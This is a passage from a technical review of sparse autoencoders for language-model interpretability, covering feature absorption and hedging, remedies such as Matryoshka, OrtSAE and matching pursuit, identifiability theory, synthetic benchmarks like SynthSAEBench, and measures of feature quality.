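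On Gemma 2 2B, at widths from 128 to 65,536, hedging was severe up to about 4,096 latents and then fell steeply, but it never reached zero. In one case, a single added latent learned to fire on stylesheets in web pages. The existing latent that lost the most responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link to stylesheets. BatchTopK autoencoders hedged more than L1 ones, possibly because the L1 penalty discourages some hedging. The newer BatchTopK rule therefore seems to have a drawback that does not show up in reconstruction scores.

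### The wrong number of active latents

Having too few active latents can cause an autoencoder to mix features, just as having too few latents can. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained BatchTopK autoencoders on artificial data with 50 known features, an average of 11 of which were present at a time. With an L0 (average number of active latents) of 11, the autoencoder learned the features exactly. At an L0 of 5, every latent mixed in parts of correlated features. At an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct, but others mixed features.

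Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then built an autoencoder from the true features and limited it to an L0 of 5 as well. Its squared error was 4.88, against 2.73 for the trained one with the mixed latents. Mixing lowers the error for the same reason as in hedging. When fewer latents can be active than there are features present, each active latent can reduce the error by partly representing the features that usually occur with its own. They also prove that below the true L0 the correct solution is not even a local minimum, so training that starts from it will move away.

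This result undermines the standard way of comparing autoencoders, which is to plot reconstruction error against L0. When L0 is too low, a perfect autoencoder would have a higher error than a bad one. Gated, JumpReLU and TopK autoencoders do reconstruct better at equal L0, but at a low L0 the improvement may come partly from mixing features more effectively.

How training reaches the right L0 also matters. The autoencoder learned the correct features when the researchers lowered L0 from 20 to 11 during training, but many latents stayed wrong when they raised it from 2 to 11.

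Nobody knows the true L0 for language models, so the researchers looked for an indirect sign of feature mixing. If latents share parts of the same features, their directions should be more similar. The researchers trained autoencoders with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B and measured the average similarity between all pairs of latent directions. It rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. On more than 100 labelled tasks, classifiers restricted to a few latents also did best at an L0 of around 200. Many public autoencoders have an L0 below 100, so the researchers conclude that most of those in use are too sparse.

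The number 200 is less certain than the general point. On one layer of Gemma 2 2B the similarity curve was almost flat over a wide range, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend using the curve to rule out an L0 that is much too low rather than to find the best one. The first-letter latents in Gemma Scope were cleanest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the earlier layers and 50 to 100 in the later ones. There may be no single right value, because the same L0 can be too low for some latents and too high for others. *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (2025) proposes a rule that avoids choosing an L0 by adding latents on each input until their combined size matches that of the activation. According to Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, this leads to a much higher L0 than most people consider practical.

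### Nested autoencoders

The best-known remedy for absorption is the Matryoshka autoencoder, which Bussmann and colleagues named after the Russian nesting dolls. It puts the latents in a fixed order and requires the first few to reconstruct the activation without the others. With sizes m₁ < m₂ < … < mₙ, where mₙ is the full width, let x̂ₘ be the reconstruction from the first m latents only. The loss is

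‖x − x̂_m₁‖² + ‖x − x̂_m₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂_mₙ‖²

plus the usual auxiliary term for dead latents. The encoder runs once, and BatchTopK chooses the active latents.

In the example with p and c, suppose the parent latent belongs to the smallest group and the child latent comes later. On the word "short", the smallest group has an error of 1 if the parent latent fires, because only c is missing. If the parent latent doesn't fire, the error is 2, the squared length of p + c. The full autoencoder reconstructs the activation exactly in both cases. Absorption therefore adds 1 to the loss every time the word occurs, a penalty that is absent from ordinary training.

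Bussmann and colleagues tested a Matryoshka autoencoder on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents in five nested groups, the smallest with 2,048. At an L0 of 40, its absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK autoencoder, and it needed one latent per first letter instead of three. It explained 70% of the variance instead of 72%, and training took about 50% longer. Automated interpretation scores were about the same for both, so these scores do not seem to reflect the cases where absorption keeps a latent from firing.

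The team also followed individual concepts in a four-layer model trained on children's stories. An autoencoder with 300 latents had one for female words, which fired on "she", "girl" and names such as Lily and Sue. In one with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka autoencoder with 25,000 latents had separate latents for Lily and Sue, as well as a latent for female names that had no such exceptions.

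The drop from 0.49 to 0.05 is the largest measured improvement in absorption among these methods. But the smallest group in the Matryoshka design is itself a narrow autoencoder, and narrow autoencoders are subject to hedging. The parent latent has to reconstruct "short" without the child latent, so adding a little of c to the parent's arrow can lower the loss. Chanin and colleagues therefore describe the design as exchanging absorption for hedging.

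Chanin and colleagues also found a way to offset one fault with the other. Absorption puts a negative amount of the child feature into the parent latent's encoder row and hedging puts in a positive amount, so with the right weights the two should cancel. Their version of the Matryoshka autoencoder multiplies each group's error by a weight, with smaller weights for smaller groups. On Gemma 2 2B, with 32,768 latents and an L0 of 40, they weighted each group at about 0.75 times the next larger one. This reduced splitting and improved two other measures compared with both the ordinary Matryoshka and the plain autoencoder, while absorption stayed low. Heavier weights on the small groups did better on a test of removing misleading correlations, and they could not explain why. They don't expect any single set of weights to suit every feature.

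Nesting also does not ensure that the same latents reappear when someone repeats the training or changes the sparsity. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) identifies this as a remaining weakness and adds a distillation stage to make the latents more stable.

### Penalties on similar latents

In the example, the merged latent's arrow has a cosine of 0.71 with both p and c, whereas the faithful arrows are at right angles and have a cosine of 0. *OrtSAE* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty on such similarity to the loss of a BatchTopK autoencoder. The penalty is the average, across latents, of the square of each latent's highest cosine with any other latent. The merged latent would contribute 0.71², or about 0.5, to this average before dividing by the number of latents.

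Comparing all pairs among 65,536 latents at every step would take too much computing. Training therefore divides the latents randomly into eight groups of 8,192 at each step and compares only pairs within the same group. Any given pair shares a group on about one step in eight, which is frequent enough over a long run, and the comparisons add little computing.

The penalty also addresses feature composition, in which a latent for "red square" replaces separate latents for "red" and "square", as happened with A + B in the triangle example. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, at a width of 65,536 and an L0 of 70, Korznikov and colleagues report 65% less absorption, 15% less composition and 9% more distinct features than in traditional autoencoders. They measured composition with a second autoencoder, which breaks the first one's arrows into shared parts where possible. Explained variance was slightly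 lower than with BatchTopK but about 2% higher than with the Matryoshka design, and interpretation scores were similar for all three.

The average cosine between each arrow and its nearest neighbour was also 2.7 times lower than with BatchTopK. The penalty trains the arrows to be less similar, so this is hardly independent evidence, and the fall in absorption is more convincing. That percentage fall is smaller than the 90% with the Matryoshka design, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the teams used different texts and L0 values.

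A deeper objection to orthogonality penalties is that the model's own features may not be at right angles. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) cites evidence that parent and child concepts tend to be orthogonal, but that concepts on the same level, such as different animals, often overlap. A penalty would push the latents for these overlapping concepts apart even where their similarity is real. OrtSAE penalises only each latent's similarity to its nearest neighbour. The penalty in *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) sums the squared dot products of every pair of latent directions, so the objection applies to it more strongly.

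Jin and colleagues, whose method appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, look at when latents fire as well as at their directions. They trace both splitting and absorption to ordinary sparsity rules, such as an L1 penalty or TopK, which treat each token separately and so don't encourage an autoencoder to use the same latent for the same feature on different tokens. Their penalty therefore squares each latent's activations over a whole batch, adds them up and takes the square root.

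Suppose 100 tokens in a batch start with S, and five of them are "short". The table gives both penalties for the two latents.

| Penalty | Faithful | Absorbed |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 100 + 5 = 105 | 95 + 5 × 1.41 = 102.1 |
| Batch penalty | √100 + √5 = 12.2 | √95 + √10 = 12.9 |

L1 is lower for the absorbed pair, but the batch penalty is lower for the faithful one. The batch penalty also discourages splitting. If one latent fires at strength 1 on four tokens, the penalty is √4 = 2, but if two latents share the tokens equally, it is √2 + √2 ≈ 2.8. L1 is 4 in both cases. If the batch penalty applied to all latents together, it would also merge unrelated features, so it pairs each latent only with its nearest neighbour and weights the result by their squared cosine. Latents at right angles therefore incur no penalty.

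Jin and colleagues can guarantee that the penalty opposes absorption only when, in effect, the general feature is much more active overall than the specific one. In autoencoders with 65,536 latents, this condition held for 88.1% of 4,555 absorbed pairs, and absorption was slight in the rest. Jin and colleagues report less splitting and less absorption with no loss in reconstruction, a combination that neither the Matryoshka design nor OrtSAE quite achieves.

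*Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) changes the encoder so that a latent can fire only if two smaller units that feed into it both fire. On Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 latents and an L0 between 8 and 64, this also lowered absorption in both TopK and Matryoshka autoencoders. A possible explanation, not yet confirmed, is that requiring both units to fire makes it harder for one latent to take over another entirely.

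### Choosing latents one after another

All these designs compute every latent in a single pass from the same activation. *From Flat to Hierarchical* replaces the single pass with matching pursuit, an older signal-processing algorithm. The encoder takes the dot product of the activation with each latent's vector and picks the latent with the highest result. It then subtracts that latent's contribution from the activation and repeats this on what remains.

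In the triangle example, when A and B were both present at strength 1, the activation was (0.5, 0.87). The ordinary encoder gave 0.5 for each, which rebuilt only half of the activation. Matching pursuit also starts by assigning 0.5 to A, but it then subtracts A's contribution, leaving (0, 0.87). From this remainder it assigns 0.75 to B, and from the next two it adds 0.375 to A and 0.19 to B. After these four steps, A is at 0.875 and B at 0.94, close to their true strengths, and the squared error has fallen from 1 to about 0.01. The repeated subtraction has removed most of the interference, which a single weighted sum per latent could not do.

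The design targets hierarchical features. Once the encoder has subtracted the parent, the remainder is at right angles to the parent's direction, so the next latent has to describe something else. In a test with artificial hierarchies, it kept parents, children and siblings separate, while the ReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders each failed in some way. Absorption can still occur. If a latent along p + c already exists, it scores 1.41 on the word "short" while the parent latent scores 1, so the encoder will choose it first.

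The main tests used four image models (CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and ViT) with 25 times as many latents as dimensions. At equal L0, matching pursuit explained more of the variance than the other autoencoders in all four models. On combined image and text data, it also found more latents that respond to a concept in both forms. The paper's main results don't include an absorption rate for a language model to compare with those for the Matryoshka design and OrtSAE.

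The method lets users change the number of active latents after training. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) restates the classical proof that another step never increases the error, whereas a TopK autoencoder can get worse when its k changes. The main drawback is that the decoder directions as a whole overlap more than in ordinary autoencoders, although the few chosen for any one input overlap less. *From Flat to Hierarchical* presents the method as a tool for studying hierarchies rather than as a generally better autoencoder, and warns that it may work poorly for features without a hierarchy.

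### Aligned training

In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) address two other faults, dead latents and the tendency of repeated runs to produce different latents. They compute an alignment score for each latent, the dot product of its encoder and decoder vectors. In ordinary autoencoders, this score is close to 1 for many latents and close to 0 for many others. They regard the latents near 0 as artefacts of training. The alignment score has a correlation of 0.32 with the automated interpretation score, which supports this view only modestly.

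Their method makes the score exactly 1 for every latent. Training adjusts a free row a, and the encoder uses

row = a + s · u, with s = (1 − a·u) / ‖u‖²

where u is the latent's arrow. If u = (1, 0) and a = (0.2, 0.5), then s = 0.8 and the row becomes (1, 0.5), whose product with u is 1. Adding one unit of the latent's arrow to the input therefore always raises its total by one. The method needs no extra loss term and no new setting to tune.

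On both Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, roughly 20% of latents were dead in ordinary ReLU autoencoders with about 4,000 latents, and almost none were dead with aligned training. On Gemma 2 2B with about 65,000 latents, aligned training also made the latents more similar across runs from different random starting points. Unlike most of the other methods, it improved reconstruction too.

None of this prevents absorption, because the absorbed solution satisfies the constraint exactly. In the example with p and c, the parent latent has the row p − c and the arrow p, whose product is 1. The merged latent has the row √2c and the arrow (p + c)/√2, whose product is also 1. Brzozowski and Chung did not report absorption rates in their main experiments, but they tested how cleanly silencing latents removes a misleading correlation, such as the one between gender and profession. On Pythia-160M, aligned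 training did better at every sparsity level. On Gemma 2 2B, it did slightly worse up to an L0 of about 110 and better above that.

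## Theory and synthetic tests of whether true features are recovered

Nobody has a list of the features in a language model, so researchers can't check a latent directly against the feature it should match. Instead, they either assume how features behave and prove what an autoencoder would find, or build artificial activations from known features and look for those features among the trained latents. Autoencoders often fail to recover the features even in these settings, which are easier than a real model. It is less clear how much of the failure comes from the encoder and how much from the directions learned in training.

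### When the features can be identified

Features are identifiable if the activations alone determine them, apart from their order. If two features A and B always occur together at the same strength, the activations are identical to those of a single feature along A + B, so no algorithm can tell the two cases apart. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that features are identifiable if each activation contains only a few of them, no two occur together too often, and their directions are well separated. The proof makes no assumption about the probabilities of features or their strengths. The condition on co-occurrence is hard to meet in language, where, for example, the word "short" never appears without the feature "starts with S".

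Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, use a weaker definition that researchers can also test on real models. They call an autoencoder identifiable if independent training runs produce nearly the same arrows and latent values. Agreement between runs is necessary but not sufficient for finding the true features, because two runs could both learn the absorbed latents from the "short" example.

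Their main condition comes from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. For latent values z and a matrix D of arrows, it requires

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

with a small δ, so that any few arrows behave almost as if they were at right angles. In the triangle example, A and B at strength 1 give ‖z‖² = 2, but A + B has a squared length of only 1, so δ is at least 0.5. With all three at strength 1, ‖z‖² is 3 and the sum is zero, so δ is at least 1 and the condition guarantees nothing. Nobody can check every combination of thousands of latents. Nelson and colleagues therefore require the condition only for combinations that occur in the data, namely the latents active on any two inputs taken together.

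Two runs must nearly agree if this holds, reconstruction error is low on almost every input, and features occur in varied enough combinations and strengths. The possible disagreement shrinks to zero as the error does. The theorem's guarantee is therefore weaker for real autoencoders, which leave a good deal of error. In the team's own runs on Pythia-160M, the squared error was between 0.15 and 0.18 for activations of length 1. Nelson and colleagues also prove that stable arrows are not sufficient, because for some sets of arrows two encoders can reconstruct equally well while activating different latents.

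### What the training loss recovers

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, study a simplified autoencoder with no offsets and no sparsity penalty, whose decoder reuses the encoder's weights. They derive a solution in which every latent points along a true feature, but the latent values are still often wrong. For example, if A, B and C in the triangle are present at strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the activation is (0.3, 0.17), and the encoder returns 0.3 for A and 0 for B and C.

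No encoder could avoid part of this error. Because A + B + C is zero, strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 produce the same activation as strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0, so an encoder that sees only the activation can't distinguish them. But a better encoder could avoid the rest of the error by finding 0.4 and 0.2, which reconstruct the activation exactly, unlike 0.3 and 0.

Neither problem arises when only one feature is present at a time. Cui and colleagues prove that, as features become extremely sparse, their solution recovers all of them. But this result requires that no two feature directions have a positive dot product. A space of n dimensions can hold at most 2n such directions, far fewer than the superposition hypothesis needs.

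The claim that the solution is optimal also has a gap, because the theorem allows spare latents. If the triangle autoencoder has four latents, pointing along (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), it reconstructs every possible activation exactly, which the true directions do not, but three of the four latents match no feature. The pessimistic conclusion still holds, for the simpler reason that the reconstruction loss does little to favour the true features without pressure towards sparsity.

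As a remedy, Cui and colleagues give less weight to errors in activation entries where more features overlap. Since the overlap is unknown in practice, they use variance as a stand-in. With 200 artificial features in 20 dimensions, the weighted version came closer to the true feature strengths when features were not very sparse. In TopK autoencoders on Pythia-160M, weights based on variance raised automated interpretation scores by an average of 3.8 percentage points over 12 layers. This gain is useful, but it doesn't confirm that the latents are closer to true features.

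### The encoder gap

Finding the best sparse code for an activation normally takes a search. An autoencoder replaces the search with one weighted sum per latent, and the resulting loss of accuracy is called the amortisation gap. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that the gap cannot be zero if there are more features than dimensions and two or more features can be present at once.

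The triangle example shows why. Suppose an encoder row r gives the correct strength of A whenever at most two features are present. Then r·A = 1. When A and B are both present at strength 1, the reading for A must still be 1, so r·B = 0. Likewise, r·C = 0. But B and C point in different directions in a plane, so only the zero vector is perpendicular to both, which contradicts r·A = 1. The general proof makes the same argument with ranks. N features need N independent readings, but an activation of M numbers can supply only M. A correct answer still exists in the triangle example, because only one combination of at most two features with positive strengths produces A + B. Matching pursuit got close to it in four steps.

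The theorem requires exact recovery of every possible combination, including those that never occur. O'Neill and colleagues point out that it is compatible with older proofs that a one-step encoder can be right with high probability on typical data. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) prove a related limit for noisy activations built from on-off features. If the directions of features A and B partly overlap, no function of a single weighted sum gives the correct probability that A is present. The evidence for A depends on how much of the activation B already explains, and one sum cannot take that into account.

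O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on synthetic data built from 16 features in 8 dimensions, with three active at a time. When they trained encoders on the true codes, the output of an encoder with an extra hidden layer had a correlation with those codes about 0.1 higher than that of the ordinary encoder. When the feature directions also had to be learned, a full search for each input was over 10% better than the autoencoder at inferring the codes and about 10% better at finding the directions.

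They also tried all three methods on GPT-2 small. Latents from the encoder with the hidden layer had a median interpretation score of 0.83, compared with about 0.6 for both the ordinary encoder and the search. The team said the search was poorly tuned. The ordinary encoder was the old L1 type, so the comparison doesn't show whether a hidden layer would help a TopK autoencoder.

Nelson and colleagues separated the encoder's effect from that of the decoder vectors. Their artificial data had 4,096 features in 768 dimensions, with 40 active at a time, and they measured how far two runs agreed on which latents were active (1 means complete agreement). With a one-step encoder that allows negative values, agreement was 0.49. Replacing that encoder with a search that used the same learned decoder vectors raised agreement to 0.91, so the disagreement came mainly from the encoder. Training with a five-step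 encoder raised it to 0.997. Ordinary TopK scored 0.11, but the features in this test could be negative, so it needed two latents for each feature and had only one.

Other evidence points to the learned directions as the problem. Vafaii and colleagues cite a controlled experiment by Barin-Pacela and colleagues in which replacing the encoder with a search did not close the gap, because the learned directions were wrong. Their own method, BeFOND, replaces the encoder with repeated updates to the latents, so that overlapping latents compete to explain the input. It also changes how the directions are learned, to correct for the slow learning of rare features. On artificial data, BeFOND found the directions more accurately than autoencoders with one-step encoders, and its advantage grew as the features overlapped more.

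### Features that are not lines

All these results treat a feature as a single direction with a strength. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) examine in *Projecting Assumptions* what shape a concept must have for a given kind of latent to isolate it. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent fires on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose three concepts form clusters at distances 1, 2 and 3 from the origin along the same line. One latent can isolate the cluster at 3 and another the cluster at 1, but none can isolate the cluster at 2. A TopK latent fires only when its activation is among the k largest, which gives it a wedge-shaped region that separates concepts by angle. But TopK's fixed number of active latents suits concepts that all have the same number of dimensions.

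In a two-dimensional test with clusters at different distances, the best ReLU and JumpReLU latents identified an outer cluster perfectly but never exceeded an F1 score of 0.5 on an inner one. TopK performed moderately well on both. In a second test, five clusters each occupied between 6 and 126 of 128 dimensions. TopK's error on a cluster fell below 20% only when k exceeded the number of dimensions in that cluster.

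SpaDE, the encoder Hindupur and colleagues designed, responds to the distance between an activation and a set of stored points. It identified both clusters in the first test perfectly, but the team doesn't present it as the best choice in general. The concepts in their tests were also mutually exclusive, so the tests provide little evidence about superposition, where several features are present at once.

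If a feature is a curve, it has no single true direction to recover. Hindupur and colleagues cite evidence that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. On a circle of radius 1, with one active latent per token, eight evenly spaced latents give an average squared error of 0.05, and 16 give 0.013. The error keeps falling as latents are added, although there is still only one concept. With two active latents per token, four latents pointing along the positive and negative axes reconstruct the whole circle exactly, but each fires on half of it. Neither solution is wrong, and the meaningful unit in both is the group of latents.

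*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) tests whether autoencoders recover 48 artificial shapes, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips. TopK autoencoders captured the space containing a shape best at an intermediate level of sparsity. At other levels, analysing the latents afterwards could still recover the shape. *Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) questions the assumption that features add up, and gives the autoencoder an extra component for interactions between them. In the first version, however, linear terms accounted for 95.5% of the component's contribution.

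### SynthSAEBench

The largest synthetic test, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's SynthSAEBench, still represents each feature as a direction but makes features occur more realistically. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with random directions adjusted to reduce their overlap. The cosine similarity between a feature and its closest neighbour averages about 0.15. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would overlap about as much in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B.

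To make one activation, the generator draws a random number for each feature, with mild correlations between the numbers, and switches on the features whose numbers are above a threshold. The most common feature has a 40% chance of firing and the rarest 0.05%. Of the features, 10,880 belong to 128 trees, in which a child such as "golden retriever" can fire only if its parent "dog" does, and children of the same parent cannot fire together. The generator then draws a strength for each active feature, scales children by the strength of their parents, and adds the active features together. On average, 34 features are active.

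The autoencoders deliberately have only 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of features, because autoencoders for language models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features. Having too few latents encourages hedging, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider avoiding it part of the task.

They score the results in two main ways. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) compares directions. It pairs each latent with a different true feature so that the total similarity is as high as possible, and then averages over the pairs:

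MCC = (sum of |cosine| over all pairs) / (number of pairs)

The F1 score compares firing. It treats each latent as a detector for the feature closest to it in direction and combines precision, the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is present, with recall, the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent fires:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

MCC and F1 can disagree. In the earlier example of absorption, five of the 100 words that start with S are "short". The parent latent has a cosine of 1 with its feature, and the merged latent has a cosine of 0.71 with "short", so the MCC is 0.85. But the parent latent has perfect precision and 95% recall, for an F1 of 0.97, and the merged latent detects "short" perfectly. The average F1 is therefore 0.99, which barely reflects the absorption. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, also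 treats directions and latent values as separate parts of recovery, and cites evidence that they are recovered best at different values of L0.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of autoencoder on 200 million samples each, with L0 from 15 to 45 and five runs per setting. The Matryoshka design scored highest on both MCC and F1, even when they changed the correlations, the depth of the trees or how often features fired. Its F1 peaked at about 0.88, and no setting gave near-perfect detection. A higher L0 raised recall and lowered precision.

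Probes trained with labels on the 4,096 most common features reached an average F1 of 0.974. The labels and a separately tuned threshold for each feature gave them an advantage, but a probe applies a threshold to a weighted sum, and a JumpReLU latent fires by the same rule. A one-step encoder can therefore detect these features almost perfectly. On this data, most of the shortfall in detection must come from the solution training finds, and little from the encoder gap.

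Matching pursuit had the highest explained variance but poor MCC and F1. To find out why, the team varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the features the same. With fewer dimensions, the features overlap more, and the other autoencoders explained less of the variance. Matching pursuit explained more, but its MCC and F1 fell. When many directions overlap, some latent will always partly fit whatever remains of the activation, so an encoder that chooses latents one at a time can keep improving the reconstruction without finding the true features. A more powerful encoder can therefore make recovery worse, at least if the autoencoder is trained only for reconstruction.

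### A test with more overlap and rarer features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, use a simpler generator but crowd the features more. They place 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with no hierarchy and no correlations. Many earlier tests had only about twice as many features as dimensions, including the one from 2022 in which plain L1 autoencoders recovered nearly everything. On average 20 features are active. The autoencoders get 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, so both settings match the truth. For each true feature, the score is the cosine with the nearest latent:

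recovery(f) = highest cosine between f and any latent's arrow

When every feature had the same 0.625% chance of firing, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. In the BatchTopK autoencoder, only three of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent.

Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on each input leaves training less room for alternative solutions, which is plausible but which they did not test. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's smaller test, when L0 was set correctly, the similar BatchTopK learned 50 features exactly. BatchTopK's failure therefore seems to depend on heavy overlap, or on training settings that happened to suit TopK, rather than on the rule itself. TopK's success shows that the features could be recovered from this data.

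The team then gave features very unequal frequencies, from about 6% down to three in a million. All four methods explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7 to 9%, almost all of them among the most frequent. Reconstruction can be decent with most features missing because, at these frequencies, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all firings, and the most common 43% for nearly 99%. Learning the remaining 57% would hardly lower an autoencoder's loss.

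### Why the two tests favour different methods

The two results are consistent because SynthSAEBench's main comparison left out plain TopK, which won the other test. Among the three methods that both teams tried, Matryoshka led in the first test and did no better than the rest in the second. The table lists the differences.

| | SynthSAEBench | Random-direction test |
|---|---|---|
| Features and dimensions | 16,384 in 768 | 3,200 in 100 |
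| Latents | 4,096 | 3,200 |
| Features active at once | 34 | 20 |
| Rarest feature | 1 in 2,000 | 3 in a million |
| Structure | Family trees, exclusion, correlation | None |
| Methods | L1, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, Matryoshka, matching pursuit | TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, Matryoshka |
| What the score averages over | Latents | True features |
| Best recovery | Matryoshka | TopK |

Structure in the data probably matters most for Matryoshka autoencoders. Nesting encourages the first latents to learn general features, which SynthSAEBench contains. The random-direction test has no general features, but the smallest group of latents still has to reconstruct activations made from 3,200 unrelated features, so each latent is more likely to mix several of them.

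The random-direction test is also much closer than SynthSAEBench to the limit of what any method could recover. In compressed sensing, recovering K active features out of N requires K log(N/K) dimensions, up to a constant factor. That comes to about 210 for SynthSAEBench, which has 768 dimensions, and about 101 for the random-direction test, which has 100. In the version of the random-direction test with unequal frequencies, half of the features are also rarer than the rarest one in SynthSAEBench.

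Finally, the scores treat missing features differently. An autoencoder whose latents were exactly the 4,096 most common features of SynthSAEBench would have an MCC of 1, but by the other test's measure it would have recovered only a quarter of the features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses such a perfect autoencoder as a control. A feature matched with a cosine of 0.7 also adds to the MCC but is left out of a count of features above 0.8.

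### From artificial data to language models

The features in both of these tests are linear by construction, so a failure has to come from the autoencoder or its training. This excludes a common defence of autoencoders that do badly on language models, that the model's features may not be linear. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower bound because a method that fails on it is unlikely to work on a real model.

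Success on a synthetic test is much weaker evidence than failure, because nobody knows how many features a language model has, how they are correlated or how deep their hierarchies go, and so nobody can make the synthetic data match. Some patterns do carry over to language models. Matryoshka autoencoders also do well on language-model benchmarks despite weaker reconstruction, and matching pursuit again reconstructs well but scores poorly.

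But a method can also become tuned to one generator. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* describes how Anthropic's model Claude, working largely on its own, raised the best F1 on SynthSAEBench from 0.88 to 0.97 and the MCC from 0.78 to 0.84. One change was to lower the number of active latents gradually during training, which had also helped in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's earlier experiments. An F1 of 0.97 is about as good as the probes, so the gap on this data was not inherent in autoencoders. In the comments, the post's author suspects that many of the high scores come from over-optimising for this one synthetic model, and plans to test the changes on a range of others.

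When Nelson and colleagues tested their five-step encoder on artificial data, two runs agreed almost perfectly on which latents were active. This success did not transfer to the language model Pythia-160M. There, the same design had the lowest reconstruction error of the four versions tested, but agreement between runs was only 0.38, slightly below the 0.40 of an ordinary TopK autoencoder.

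## How feature quality is measured on language models

Researchers have no list of a language model's true features, so they judge autoencoders by proxy measures. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) combines eight such measures in a public benchmark and applies them to more than 200 autoencoders. Other teams have proposed scores for monosemanticity itself. Few of these measures assess more than one of the three senses of "monosemantic": that a feature is easy to describe, that it fires for every instance of one concept and for nothing else, or that the model uses it.

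### Reconstruction

Explained variance treats all errors of the same size alike, even those that make no difference to the model. Loss recovered instead weighs errors by their effect on the model's predictions. Researchers run the model on the same text three times: unchanged, with the activations at one layer replaced by the autoencoder's reconstructions, and with those activations set to zero. Each run gives an average loss, the model's error in predicting the next token, and

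loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with reconstructions) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

If the three losses are 3.0, 3.2 and 12, the result is 8.8/9, or 98%. Setting a whole layer to zero raises the loss so much that a percentage near 100 can still accompany a noticeable drop in quality.

Both measures concern all the latents together, so neither shows whether any single latent has one meaning.

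### Describing a latent and testing the description

Automated interpretation is the usual test of whether latents are easy to describe. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with a latent that activates in snippets such as "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat".

Researchers first record a latent's activity over 10 million tokens of text. They then show a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, 40 snippets of 32 tokens each, with the tokens on which the latent fires marked, and the model writes a description of the latent. For one latent, it described prepositions and verbs of movement or change, often a return or a reversal. A scorer, also a language model, then receives the description and a set of new snippets and must pick out those on which the latent fires. Given the description in this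 example, the scorer should accept "We needed to go back to" and reject "Is that 35% excluding stock". The latent's score is the scorer's accuracy.

In detection, the scorer judges whether a description fits each snippet as a whole. In fuzzing, the scorer judges whether the right tokens in each snippet have been marked. A description that names the right words but not the contexts in which they matter can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection. Both methods cost at most a fifth as much as simulation, the older method that Cunningham and colleagues used. When people rated 81 descriptions, their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores.

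The choice of snippets affects the result. Descriptions written from a latent's strongest firings are concise and rule out unrelated text well, but they fail on its weaker firings. Descriptions written from the whole range of firings cover more but are sometimes too broad to mean much. A test that uses only strong firings will make a latent look more monosemantic than it is.

SAEBench uses detection with 14 snippets per latent: the two on which the latent fires most strongly, two sampled in proportion to activation strength, and ten chosen at random. Always answering "inactive" would be right for about ten of the 14, or 71%, so differences between autoencoders are confined to a narrow part of the scale.

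Some latents are easier to describe by their effect on the output than by the texts that activate them. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation, although the texts that activate it show no simple pattern. For such latents they propose intervention scoring, in which they strengthen the latent while the model writes and measure how much more probable a scorer finds its description after reading the altered text than after reading the normal text. Latents with low fuzzing scores did slightly better on this test, so the usual scores are probably too low for latents that mainly influence the output. Intervention scoring is the only one of these methods that gives evidence about whether a latent has a causal role in the model.

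### Looking for a known concept

Sparse probing looks for the latent that best matches a given concept. Karvonen and colleagues use 35 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising a profession from a biography, the language of a parliamentary speech or the programming language of a file. For each task they average every latent's activity over the tokens of each text and select the latent whose average differs most between positive and negative examples. They then train a classifier on that one latent and test it on new texts. High accuracy requires the latent to fire on most instances of the concept and on little else, which is the stricter sense of monosemantic. But the test covers only labelled concepts, and so only a tiny share of the latents.

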